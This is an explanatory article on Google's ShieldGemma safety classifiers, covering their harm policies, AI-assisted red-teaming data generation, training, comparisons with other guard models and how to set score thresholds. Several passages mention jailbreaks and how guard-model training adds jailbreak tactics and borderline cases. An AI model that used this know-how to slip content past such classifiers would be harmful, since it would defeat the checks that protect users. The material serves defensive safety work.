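# ShieldGemma: Google's open safety classifiers for text and images

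## What ShieldGemma is and when to choose it

ShieldGemma is a family of open-weight models from Google that judge whether text or an image breaks a written safety policy. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the trained parameters, run the models on their own machines and fine-tune them. Google released three text models in July 2024 and an image model, ShieldGemma 2, in March 2025. All four are guard models, which check the inputs or outputs of another AI system. Google built them from Gemma, its line of small open models.

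Developers add a guard model because even a chatbot with safety tuning and a well-designed prompt template can produce harmful output, as Google acknowledges in its guidance on safeguards. A separate guard also lets developers tighten or replace the check without changing the chatbot.

### Where the check happens

An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the chatbot. It has to catch requests for harmful content, and also messages that look harmless but are meant to manipulate the chatbot into a harmful reply. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on the text models, counts both as violations.

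An output filter checks the chatbot's reply, using the user's message as context. It needs that context because a reply such as "about two hundred grams" could belong to a cake recipe or to instructions for a bomb.

*Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) recommends using ShieldGemma 2 to check images going into a vision-language model, which takes images along with text, or coming out of an image generator. The paper also suggests using it to build datasets, where a developer runs the classifier over a whole collection and removes or labels harmful images before training on it. A slow model is acceptable for this use because nobody is waiting for the result.

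Developers who use a live filter need to decide what users see after a block, since otherwise they see nothing. Most chatbots show a canned apology.

### How a language model becomes a classifier

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Google turns this into a classifier by ending the prompt with a yes-or-no question. The prompt for a text check begins by describing the model as a policy expert. It then gives the user's message, the chatbot's reply if there is one, and the safety policy, which is the written rule to apply. It ends with the question of whether the content violates that rule.

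The software around the model then reads the probabilities of two tokens, "Yes" and "No", and turns them into a violation score from 0 to 1, so the model never has to generate any text. Google calls this scoring mode, and Zeng, Liu and colleagues strongly advise against using the models any other way. ShieldGemma can still respond to any text like an ordinary language model, but it has had no additional safety training for conversation, so it might produce the kind of content it is meant to detect if used as a chatbot.

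The application treats content as violating if its violation score is at or above a threshold. A children's homework helper and a crime-fiction editor can run the same model with different thresholds. Some earlier guard models, including WildGuard, gave only a verdict, with no threshold to adjust.

### Counting right and wrong flags

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake at every threshold, and the standard metrics are ways of counting them. In an invented example, one classifier is run at two thresholds on the same 1,000 messages, of which 100 violate the policy and 900 are harmless.

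| Threshold | Violations flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 900 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 4.4% |
| 0.8 | 60 of 100 | 5 of 900 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.6% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, 80 out of 120 in the first row. Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags, 80 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 40 out of 900. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

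Both rows have the same F1, but the stricter setting misses twice as many violations, and the looser one blocks eight times as many harmless messages. F1 describes a single threshold and doesn't account for which mistake is worse.

AU-PRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that scores items at random gets roughly the share of violating items in the data, which is 0.10 here.

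Precision depends on how common violations are. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 messages violate the policy and the classifier is as good as in the first row. It flags 8 of the 10 violations and about 44 of the 990 harmless messages, so precision drops from 67% to 15%. Precision measured on a test set full of violations is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic where they are rare.

### The four models

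| Model | Released | Base model | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B, 9B and 27B | 31 July 2024 | Gemma 2 | A policy and English text: a user's message, alone or with the chatbot's reply | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" |
| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | 12 March 2025 | Gemma 3 | A policy and one image, natural or synthetic | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" |

The B stands for billions of parameters. Despite its number, ShieldGemma 2 does not replace the text models. An application that handles both text and pictures needs ShieldGemma 2 and one of the text models.

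Which size of text model to choose depends mostly on how quickly the result is needed. The launch announcement, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), recommends the 2B model for online classification, where a user is waiting, and the 9B and 27B models for offline work. Zeng, Liu and colleagues add that large models may suit use as judges, where one language model grades another's output.

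Hardware requirements also favor the smaller models. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the 27B model's weights take up about 54 gigabytes and the 9B model's about 18. Google's *Use Gemma open models*, a guide for its cloud customers, matches the 2B version of the underlying Gemma 2 model to laptops and mobile devices, the 9B to high-end desktops and servers, and the 27B to large servers or clusters. It matches ShieldGemma 2 to desktops and small servers.

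Guardrails AI, which packages the 2B model as a ready-made validator, recommends checking one policy at a time because the model does not officially support several at once. Checking both the message and the reply against four policies therefore takes eight runs of the model per exchange. The larger models were only slightly more accurate in Google's own tests, so 2B is the sensible place to start for a live filter. The 9B model is worth using only if it does better when tested on the application's own data.

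### What counts as harm

Google's definitions set the limits of what the models can reasonably catch. In brief:

| Harm category | Text models | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | References to sexual acts and other lewd content; medical terms and sex education are allowed | Explicit or graphic sexual acts, including pornography and depictions of rape |
| Dangerous content | Harm to oneself or others, such as building explosives, promoting terrorism or instructions for suicide | Anything that facilitates or encourages activities that could cause real-world harm, with the same examples |
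| Hate speech | Attacks on people, or dehumanizing them, over a protected attribute such as race, religion or disability; positive references are allowed | No policy |
| Harassment | Malicious, bullying or abusive content aimed at another person, including threats | No policy |
| Violence and gore | Definition exists, but Google does not recommend a policy | Shocking or gratuitous violence, such as extreme injury or cruelty to animals |
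| Obscenity and profanity | Definition exists, but Google does not recommend a policy | No policy |

For text, Zeng, Liu and colleagues define and train on six categories, but they report results by category for only the first four. Google's *Model Page*, the model card for the text models, also gives policy wording for only those four. This may be because the test data contain just 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity, compared with 239 of harassment, the smallest of the main four. The pipeline that generated most of the training examples also targeted only the main four. A developer can still put a violence policy into the prompt, but Google has published no figure for how well it works.

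ShieldGemma's definitions have gaps that matter when choosing a tool. None of them mentions fraud, privacy or election misinformation. The image model has no hate policy, so by default it doesn't cover a swastika on a wall unless the picture also meets another definition. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) also lists two kinds of input as outside the model's scope. These are images whose harm comes from combining a picture with overlaid text, such as hateful memes, and conversations that mix text with several images.

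The prompt format lets a developer write a custom policy to fill the gaps. Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues list user-defined policies among the image model's advantages, but acknowledge that they fine-tuned it only for the three default policies. The model cards for both generations also warn that results are highly sensitive to the wording of the policy. A custom policy is therefore best treated as an experiment and tested on its own labelled test set.

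### Toolkit, downloads and licence

ShieldGemma is part of Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a collection of recommendations, tools, datasets and models for developers who build on Gemma. The toolkit also includes SynthID Text, which watermarks generated text, and a method called agile classifiers, which is the natural alternative when none of ShieldGemma's categories fits. With this method, the developer fine-tunes an ordinary Gemma model on a small set of labelled examples. Google reports an F1 of 0.80 on a hate-speech dataset after training on only 200 examples. Unlike ShieldGemma, this method requires the developer to have labelled data.

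The weights can be downloaded from Kaggle and Hugging Face, two sites that host models and datasets. On Hugging Face, users must first log in and accept Google's licence, and approval is immediate.

That licence is Google's own *Gemma Terms of Use*, not a standard open-source licence. Anyone who distributes the model, or a modified version of it, must include Google's use restrictions in their own agreement with the recipient, supply a copy of the terms and mark the files they changed. Offering the model's functionality through an API also counts as distribution. The restrictions come from a separate prohibited-use policy, which bars uses such as generating terrorist content or spam and trying to circumvent safety filters. Google may restrict, remotely or otherwise, any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. If it terminates the agreement over a breach, the user must delete every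 copy of the model.

In April 2026, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits modification and reuse without a list of prohibited uses. The change did not apply to ShieldGemma, which is built on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In June 2026, Google's *ShieldGemma model card* for the image model still linked to the old terms and the prohibited-use policy.

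A ShieldGemma built on Gemma 4 would presumably settle the matter, but none had appeared by mid-2026. In August, Google's *ShieldGemma* page listed only the two existing generations, and the cloud guide, which already included Gemma 4, listed ShieldGemma 2 as its only safety classifier. At the March 2025 launch, Kurniawan and colleagues had looked forward to smaller sizes and more harm areas "in the near future". Google has kept other specialized Gemma models current. For example, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026) introduced a new generation of Google's embedding model, which turns content into vectors for search, in October.

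### Open alternatives

Other developers have since released their own safety classifiers. Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, is a 12B model that takes both text and images. It labels content safe or unsafe, lists codes for the violated categories from a standard list, and comes under Meta's own Llama licence. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from September 2025, handles only text, in 119 languages and in sizes from 0.6B to 8B. It adds a middle verdict, "controversial", and one variant checks a reply token by token as the chatbot writes it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard followed in October 2025 at 20B and 120B. It applies a policy written by the developer and generates a chain of reasoning before its verdict, which makes it slower than a model that reads off two probabilities. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are both licensed under Apache 2.0.

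Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is the closest to ShieldGemma in design. It also computes a score by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a question. But a single 3B model handles text, images and the two together, and it runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a prompt with three fields: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question that states the policy, and the content to judge. The question can be about something other than harm, such as whether the chatbot refused a request.

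The larger difference is in the training. ShieldGemma's policy is in the prompt, where anyone can edit it, but its training covered only a few policies. Mistral's objection that most guard models have a fixed list of harm categories built into their weights is therefore only partly true of ShieldGemma. *Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral's technical report, describes training meant to prepare the model for policies not seen in training. A language model rewrites a harmless text so that it violates one policy but not a closely related one, for example physical violence but not kidnapping. Shieldstral then learns to answer "yes" when asked about the first policy and "no" when asked about the second, for the same text. The training also varies the phrasing of instructions and questions, which addresses the sensitivity to wording that Google warns about.

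Shieldstral has the better design on paper for developers who write custom policies, need text and images in one model, or want an Apache licence. ShieldGemma remains a reasonable choice for English text that falls under its four recommended categories, particularly if a 27B version would be useful for offline review. It is also two years older, so outside researchers have had more time to find its weaknesses.

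## How the classifiers were trained

Google made every ShieldGemma model by supervised fine-tuning. It took an existing Gemma model, showed it examples with the correct answer attached, and adjusted the parameters to make that answer more likely. Google trained the image model on generated pictures and a larger number of real ones from the web. The text models learned mostly from synthetic data written by other models. Real conversations with chatbots are plentiful, but few contain violations or determined attacks, and using them raises privacy concerns, as Zeng, Liu and colleagues explain in *ShieldGemma*.

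### Writing the text examples

The training method for the text classifiers starts from AART (AI-assisted red-teaming), which uses AI to help attack a system on purpose and find its weaknesses. Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues introduced it in *AART* (2023) to test new products, not to train classifiers. A developer has a language model list harmful topics, text formats and regions, edits the lists, and then has the model write prompts that combine items from them. The model also explains why each prompt is harmful and how it fits the chosen region and format. The researchers checked 120 of these prompts and judged 92.5% good enough for testing. Almost all mentioned the intended topic, but only 85% asked for one of the listed formats in a sensible way.

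Google used Gemini, its family of large general-purpose models, to write training prompts for ShieldGemma. Gemini first listed topics and subtopics for the four main harm categories, with reasons why each could be harmful. It also listed things people use chatbots to write, such as emails and tweets. It then wrote prompts to match combinations of these. For example, one prompt combined hate speech, the topic "chef", the subtopic "stereotype", a report as the format, and the UK as the place. In it, a restaurant worker who is looking for a new head chef asks for a report on how "hot-headed, temperamental, and bossy" head chefs are.

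That is probably not hate speech under Google's definition, since cooks are not a protected group. The generator is often unreliable at producing the requested violation, so Google had human raters assign the labels.

A second model wrote harmful or harmless replies to some of the prompts, as instructed. The resulting dataset had 50,000 prompts and 50,000 prompt-reply pairs, spread evenly over topics, uses and harm categories.

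Google then added 20,000 examples to the set. A critic model received a batch of examples and suggested how to make them more varied in meaning and sentence structure, and another model wrote a new example that followed the suggestions. A parallel run was designed to produce harder examples. Each run produced 5,000 prompts and 5,000 pairs.

The last 14,000 examples came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless chatbots. Google kept only the opening message from half of these conversations, and the opening message and its reply from the other half. This brought the total to 134,000 examples, none of which had a label Google was willing to train on.

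### Choosing 15,000 to label

Paying three people to read 134,000 texts would be expensive, and much of the effort would go into near-duplicates and obvious cases. Google therefore chose a subset with Cluster-Margin, an active learning algorithm, meaning one that picks the examples most worth labelling. It works as follows:

1. **Embed.** BERT, an older language model, turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
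2. **Cluster.** A clustering algorithm groups texts that lie close together. Agglomerative clustering, for example, starts with every text in its own group and keeps merging the two nearest groups until even the nearest are too far apart.
3. **Find the uncertain cases.** Gemma 1 estimates the probability *p* that a text violates any of the policies. The margin is |*p* − 0.5|, so a text at 0.55 has a margin of 0.05 and one at 0.98 has a margin of 0.48. The algorithm prefers small margins.
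4. **Keep some confident cases.** Google also kept 10% of the examples with large margins, because Gemma 1 can be confident and wrong.
5. **Draw in turn.** The algorithm takes one text from each cluster, then goes round again until it has enough. A cluster of 500 similar questions about pipe bombs gets no more picks per round than a cluster of three about a rare poison.

Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, who introduced the algorithm in *Batch Active Learning at Scale*, start each round with the smallest clusters because these come from the sparsest regions of the data. They define the margin as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. With two classes, this is |*p* − (1 − *p*)|, which is twice Google's number, so both versions rank the examples in the same order.

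It is less clear how much the clustering helps. Citovsky and colleagues tested it on image classification. In batches of a million labels, Cluster-Margin needed only 37% as many labels to match the best result of plain margin sampling, which skips the clusters. In batches of 100,000 it needed 71%, so the advantage shrank with the batch size, and Google's batch was far smaller. *Is margin all you need?* (2022) found that plain margin sampling matched or beat more elaborate methods on nearly all the tabular datasets it covered. However, model-written text tends to be repetitive, which is the problem that clustering addresses. Google published no comparison for its own data.

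*Granite Guardian* (2024), a paper on another family of guard models, also describes sending uncertain cases to human raters, as Google did. The paper reports using early versions of the classifier to score unlabelled HH-RLHF examples and sampling first from those with scores near 0.5.

Google selected 15,000 examples, half of them prompts and half prompt-response pairs. It used 10,500 for training, to match the size of the first Llama Guard's training set, and kept 4,500 for testing. Both sets therefore have the same origin, and both contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic would.

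### Human labels and identity swaps

Three raters judged each example, and the majority decided the label. When an example paired a user's message with a reply, they judged only whether the reply broke the policy, using the message as context.

The model had been asked to generate equal amounts of each harm, but the results were much less even. In the test set, raters found 2,671 harmless examples, 895 cases of hate speech, 383 of dangerous content and 360 of sexually explicit content. Harassment was rarer still.

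The next step, counterfactual fairness expansion, is meant to stop the classifier from treating the mere mention of a group as a sign of harm. A language model looks for identity terms in a training example, such as "male" or "Japanese". Software picks another term at random from the same category (gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation or religion), and a language model rewrites the text with the new term while preserving its meaning and grammar. People then remove bad rewrites, and the new text keeps the old label. If "Women are too stupid to vote" violates the policy, so does "Men are too stupid to vote". This step adds examples after the selection, so the final training set was larger than 10,500, but *ShieldGemma* doesn't give its size.

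Google acknowledges that even with the swaps, the label can still change when one group replaces another. It attributes this largely to biases in the data used to pretrain the underlying model. It also warns that language models may not fully recognize implicit harm that depends on cultural context.

Identity swaps don't work well for that second problem. A suggestion that Jewish colleagues should wear a yellow star refers to Nazi persecution, and the reference disappears if "Jewish" becomes "Methodist". Generating prompts for different places doesn't solve it either, since the prompts are all in English and reflect what one model associates with each place. In the AART demonstration, five region names accounted for 53.4% of all the regions mentioned, even though the list covered the whole world.

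### Fine-tuning the text models

Google fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, which it had already trained to follow requests. Each training prompt contained the definition of one harm category, and the correct output was a single token, "Yes" or "No".

Google trained all three sizes for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.000001, and a maximum length of about 8,000 tokens. It then kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. Each run processed 64,000 training prompts, which is about six passes over 10,500 examples, or about one pass if each example appeared once under each of the six policies. Either way, the training was short, so most of the classifier's ability to process language and recognize harm must come from Gemma 2 itself.

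### What changed for images

Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on images from two sources. The synthetic images came from an internal pipeline that *Orchestrating Synthetic Data with Reasoning* introduced as Simula. The method needs no sample of real data to start from. It builds taxonomies (trees of categories) to cover the subject broadly, then refines individual examples to make them more varied and complex.

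The pipeline for ShieldGemma 2 used separate trees for topics, contexts, demographic groups, places and image styles. In the topic tree, for instance, "terrorism" branched into "arms and ammunition". The pipeline combined the ends of branches into a description of an image. Terrorism, arms, social media, Africa and Pointillism, for example, became a description of a Pointillist painting of a man firing an AK-47 into a crowded market in Marrakech. Imagen, Google's image generator, then produced about 10,000 images for each of the three policies, in various shapes and resolutions. Google reviewed the results as it went and adjusted the trees, the examples in the prompts and the model settings.

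The real pictures came from WebLI, a Google collection of roughly 10 billion web images with captions. Google took a large random sample and ran a text safety classifier over the captions. It kept images whose caption had a violation probability above 0.1 in at least one category, and drew 120,000 of these at random. This threshold is low, so the set presumably includes many harmless pictures with slightly suspicious captions, which are useful as counterexamples. However, the method misses gruesome photographs with bland captions. According to the model card, Google also filtered out child sexual abuse material.

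The biggest change was that Gemini 2 Flash, a fast general-purpose model, labelled the training images instead of human raters. Its prompt contained the detailed policy and a few worked examples, and a technique called Tree-of-Thoughts split the judgment into smaller questions arranged as a decision tree. Google did this to reduce cost and save time, since a new policy needs only a new prompt and a handful of examples. People still labelled and checked images during evaluation.

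Google also changed what the model learned to output. For a random half of the training data, the correct output was again just "Yes" or "No". For the other half, it was a label with a short rationale, which a separate language model had condensed from Gemini's longer reasoning. ShieldGemma 2 never writes a rationale in scoring mode, but Google hoped that training it on rationales would also improve its one-token answer. *ShieldGemma 2* reports no experiment that isolates this effect. The other settings were similar to those for text. Google trained the 4B version of Gemma 3 for 4,000 steps, with a larger batch size of 64.

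### Borderline adversarial data

Another set of images targeted cases near the boundary of each policy. Every synthetic image starts as a written description, which a text classifier can check before the image is generated. Google generated descriptions that ShieldGemma 1 and a much larger judge based on Gemini classified differently. Some were harmless descriptions that ShieldGemma 1 flagged, and others were violations that it missed. Google then turned these descriptions into images and added them to the training data.

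This is the only part of either training recipe that Google tested by leaving it out. The table gives precision, recall and F1 in percent on Google's internal test set.

| Policy | With borderline data | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 87.6 / 89.7 / 88.6 | 85.9 / 91.4 / 88.6 |
| Dangerous content | 95.6 / 91.9 / 93.7 | 91.8 / 90.9 / 91.3 |
| Violence and gore | 80.3 / 90.4 / 85.0 | 76.1 / 89.6 / 82.3 |

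F1 rose by 2.4 points for dangerous content and 2.7 for violence, and did not change for sexually explicit content. Nearly all of the gain came from precision, so the extra data mainly helped the model avoid flagging harmless images.

The gains are small in absolute terms. The test set has only about 500 images per policy, of which 67% violate the dangerous-content policy and 32% the violence policy, so the gains amount to roughly 13 fewer false alarms for dangerous content and 10 fewer for violence. The test images also came from Google's own synthetic pipeline, so it is unclear whether photographs would show the same improvement. Still, the method takes few resources and is easy to copy for anyone who has a small classifier and a better, slower one.

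### Human labels or model labels

Having three raters label each of 15,000 texts takes 45,000 judgments. Doing the same for the roughly 150,000 images in the second recipe would take about 450,000 and expose people to a lot of unpleasant material. Labels from a model are an obvious alternative, and the evidence from text suggests they are fairly good.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label most of its training data and compared GPT-4's labels on 500 items with the majority vote of human annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the vote on 92% of items when judging whether a prompt was harmful, and on 82% when judging whether a reply was harmful. For Qwen3Guard, Alibaba combined the votes of several of its own models. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), these votes reached an F1 above 0.9 against a set labelled by people. For images, *GuardTrace-VL* (2025)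 found that the votes of three different multimodal models were reliable when compared with expert labels.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. The annotators for WildGuard's test set reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 on harmful prompts and 0.50 on harmful replies. This statistic measures agreement, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. *BingoGuard* (2025) reports 0.53 for people rating how severe harmful replies were. GPT-4's agreement with people was also lower on replies than on prompts, so some of its apparent errors are probably in cases where people disagree too.

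A majority vote gives the same label to a text that all three raters judged harmful and one that only two did. Losing this distinction matters more than usual for ShieldGemma's text models because Cluster-Margin deliberately selected doubtful cases. Later developers have tried to record disagreement. Alibaba trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half of its data, ran them on the other half, and marked an example "controversial" where they disagreed. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes relabelling examples as "Borderline" when the votes are not unanimous.

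The image recipe has a different weakness because it relies on one model, so there is no vote to show which labels are doubtful. *ShieldGemma 2* also gives no agreement rate between Gemini's training labels and human ones. If Gemini consistently misreads a policy, training on more images will reinforce the mistake. The borderline data can't correct it, since a Gemini model judged those examples too. Human labels look safer for a small set of difficult examples, but model labels are hard to avoid for a large one. A developer who uses model labels should at least have people check a few hundred of them.

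### Small sets and large ones

ShieldGemma's text models had very little training data by the standards of later guard models.

| Guard model | Training examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 10,500 texts, plus identity swaps | Three people per example |
| WildGuard | 86,759 texts | Mostly GPT-4 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | About 150,000 images, plus borderline data | Gemini 2 Flash |
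| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million texts | People and several Qwen models |
| Shieldstral | 54.1 million texts and images | Mostly public datasets, checked by a model |

The differences are smaller than they appear from these numbers. Only about 22% of Qwen3Guard's data, some 260,000 examples, is in English, and part of the rest is translated. Shieldstral's total includes the same content many times, because Mistral pairs each text with several questions and repeats the positive examples in different wording.

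It is hard to establish whether more data makes a better classifier. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3Guard with YuFeng-XGuard, which Alibaba trained from the same 8B base model on 2.80 million examples. YuFeng-XGuard had a higher F1 on chatbots' final replies (86.1% against 83.6%), but the two were practically equal on prompts. Wu and colleagues call the comparison suggestive at best because the labels and training methods also differed.

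*Shieldstral* reports that training on public datasets alone gave an F1 of 61.1% on a validation set of fine-grained policies. Adding 4.4 million generated examples, designed to teach the difference between closely related harms, raised it to 84.4%. These examples made up less than a tenth of the final data. On an ordinary safety benchmark, they lowered F1 from 88.5% to 87.1%. The content of the examples seems to matter more than their number, which supports Google's decision to select examples carefully.

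But selection can't fill the gaps in ShieldGemma's pool. Nearly half of WildGuard's training items contain a jailbreak, a request disguised to get past a chatbot's safety training. Rao and colleagues collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations and rewrote each prompt, including the harmless ones, using a combination of two to seven tactics. Google asked for "adversarial" and "difficult" prompts but had no comparable step, and Radharapu and colleagues warn that data generated by language models may overlook new kinds of attack.

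WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were also trained on harmless prompts that look like harmful ones. Alibaba, for example, pairs a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Google's identity swaps do something similar for the names of groups, but its text recipe has no equivalent for verbs like "kill" or "shoot", which may be one reason Google warns that the text models can be overly conservative. Developers who expect jailbreaks, or whose users write about killing computer processes or shooting films, should include such messages in their own tests before relying on ShieldGemma.

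## How to run a check and set the threshold

Google supplies the prompt template and the scoring formula for a ShieldGemma check, but the developer has to choose the threshold.

### Filling in the prompt

Every prompt contains a role, the content to judge, one policy and a closing question. Google words the template differently for each kind of content.

| | User's message | Chatbot's reply | Image |
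|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judges | "a user prompt" | "an AI response to prompt" | "a generated or real image" |
| Content | The message | The message, then the reply | The image, ahead of all the text |
| Policy begins | "The prompt shall not contain or seek generation of content that" | "The chatbot shall not generate content that" | "The image shall not contain content that" |
| Question | "Does the human question violate the above principle?" | "Does the Chatbot Response violate the above principle?" | "Does the image violate the above policy?" |

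The words "seek generation of" cover a polite request for a racist joke, even though the request itself contains nothing hateful. The template for checking replies omits these words because a chatbot's refusal of such a request does not violate the policy.

A guard model can easily judge the user's message when it should judge the reply. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 harmless replies first with a harmless user message and then with a harmful one. Qwen3Guard flagged the replies 42 percentage points more often when the message was harmful. ShieldGemma's rate did not rise, which they attribute to its separate templates.

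The text templates also include an instruction to explain the answer step by step. In scoring mode the software stops before the model writes the explanation, but the instruction should stay in the prompt because Google trained the models with it. The image template instead includes an instruction to follow the policy's exact wording and not interpret beyond it.

Google has published two versions of the hate-speech policy. The one in its example prompt lists eight protected attributes. The longer one adds age, veteran status and gender identity, and explicitly allows positive references to a protected group. Either version works, but a threshold chosen with one needs retesting before use with the other.

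### One policy at a time

Google trained the models on prompts that each contain a single policy, so each policy needs a separate check. The overall score is the highest of the results. If a message scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.31 on the four text policies, its overall score is 0.62. The average, 0.27, would obscure a fairly clear violation of one policy because the other three scores are low.

False alarms add up under this rule. If each of four policies wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the combined filter can block up to 4% of them. A developer can also set a separate threshold for each policy and block anything that reaches one of them, which is better when mistakes are more serious for some policies than for others. The highest-scoring policy isn't always a good explanation to give the user, since categories overlap. Google's raters marked 141 of the company's test examples as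 violating more than one policy.

Several passes don't have to take several times as much computation. A language model processes its input from left to right, so prompts that begin the same way can share the work on that beginning. *ShieldGemma 2* recommends this technique, called context caching, for checking one image against several policies. The software processes the image and the opening instructions once, then only the policy and the question for each further pass. The text template also puts the content before the policy, so caching should save computation on a long reply too. An input check and an output check can't share a cache because their opening sentences differ.

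Hugging Face's documentation page *ShieldGemma 2* describes a processor that builds one prompt for each pair of image and policy, so ten images and three policies make 30 prompts. Developers can add policies under new names or overwrite a default policy by reusing its name.

### From two probabilities to one score

Both generations of ShieldGemma use the same formula:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + a) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2a)

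LL is a token's log likelihood, the natural logarithm of its probability, so exp(LL) is the probability itself. T is the temperature and a is a smoothing term. *ShieldGemma* uses T = 1 and a = 0 for its results, so the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

In an invented example, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.48. The other 0.40 goes to tokens that the formula ignores.

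| Setting | Calculation | Score | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, a = 0 | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) | 0.20 | Flagged | Allowed |
| T = 2, a = 0 | 0.346 / (0.346 + 0.693) | 0.33 | Flagged | Flagged |
| T = 1, a = 0.1 | (0.12 + 0.1) / (0.12 + 0.48 + 0.2) | 0.275 | Flagged | Allowed |

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability. Temperatures above 1 and positive smoothing both pull scores towards 0.5. Without smoothing (a = 0), temperature doesn't change the order of the scores, so a threshold of 0.30 at T = 1 gives the same verdicts as one of about 0.40 at T = 2.

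Smoothing can change the order of scores because it has more effect when "Yes" and "No" are both unlikely. Probabilities of 0.012 and 0.048 also give 0.20 without smoothing, but 0.43 with a = 0.1. This may be a useful sign that the model is not really answering the question. Keeping Google's values and adjusting only the threshold is simplest for most developers.

### Choosing the threshold

The obvious default threshold is 0.5, which with a = 0 means taking whichever of "Yes" and "No" is more likely. On Google's test images, this lowered ShieldGemma 2's F1 by only 0.8% compared with the best threshold, but it can be a poor choice for the text models. Lek and colleagues ran the 2B model on SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies, and got an AU-PRC of 0.91 but an F1 of 0.26 at this threshold. The model ranked the replies well, but most of the violations must have scored below 0.5. The 27B model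 had the same problem, with an F1 of 0.28, while the 9B model reached 0.63.

A developer therefore needs a labelled sample from the application itself. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical AI, sets out a procedure for any adjustable cutoff, and it adapts well to a guard model:

1. Run the classifier in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic but blocks nothing.
2. Collect a few hundred items for each use, which *ClinGuard* treats as a working minimum. Violations are usually rare, so take extra items with high scores and extra items near the likely threshold. Record how much extra, and weight the results to undo it.
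3. Have people who did not write the policy label the items. Keep their disagreements, since these often show that the policy is unclear.
4. Put part of the sample aside. Choose the threshold on one part and measure its performance on the other.
5. Decide how much a miss costs compared with a false alarm, and calculate the total cost at each candidate threshold.
6. Write down the chosen threshold and the reason for it, switch the filter on, and watch the rate of false alarms. Repeat the procedure after any change to the model, the policy wording or the chatbot.

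The fourth step guards against choosing a threshold that happens to suit one sample. *GuardNet* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on chatbots, reports that moving one classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 raised its F1 from about 0.77 to 0.92. It recommends tuning thresholds on separate validation data so that the test set remains a fair measure.

For the fifth step, suppose that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier misses 20% of violations and flags 4.4% of harmless messages. At 0.8, it misses 40% of violations and flags 0.6% of harmless messages. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 1,000 messages, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10.

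| Threshold | With 100 violations | With 10 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 × 10 + 40 = 240 | 2 × 10 + 44 = 64 |
| 0.8 | 40 × 10 + 5 = 405 | 4 × 10 + 6 = 46 |

The lower threshold is better when violations are common, and the higher one when they are rare. A developer who fills the sample with violations and skips the weighting in the second step will therefore choose a threshold that blocks too much.

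Some teams find it easier to set a limit on false alarms than to decide how bad a miss is. They can use the lowest threshold that flags no more than, say, 1% of harmless messages. Measuring that rate reliably takes a lot of harmless examples, because 1% of 300 is only three messages.

Setting a threshold also requires scores that are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Reading ShieldGemma's probabilities before it writes anything should help avoid this problem.

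### Why a score is not a probability

If violation scores were true probabilities, a developer could calculate the threshold from only the harm of a false alarm, f, and the harm of a miss, m. Blocking a message is worthwhile when the probability that it is a violation exceeds f / (f + m). If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 0.09.

The score measures how strongly the model prefers one token to another, after training on data with far more violations and borderline cases than ordinary traffic has. The formula doesn't guarantee that the score equals a message's real chance of being a violation. The message in the worked example scored 0.20, 0.33 or 0.275 depending on the settings, and at most one of these can be its real chance.

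Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. A violation score of 0.2 counts as a "No" with a confidence of 0.8. The researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

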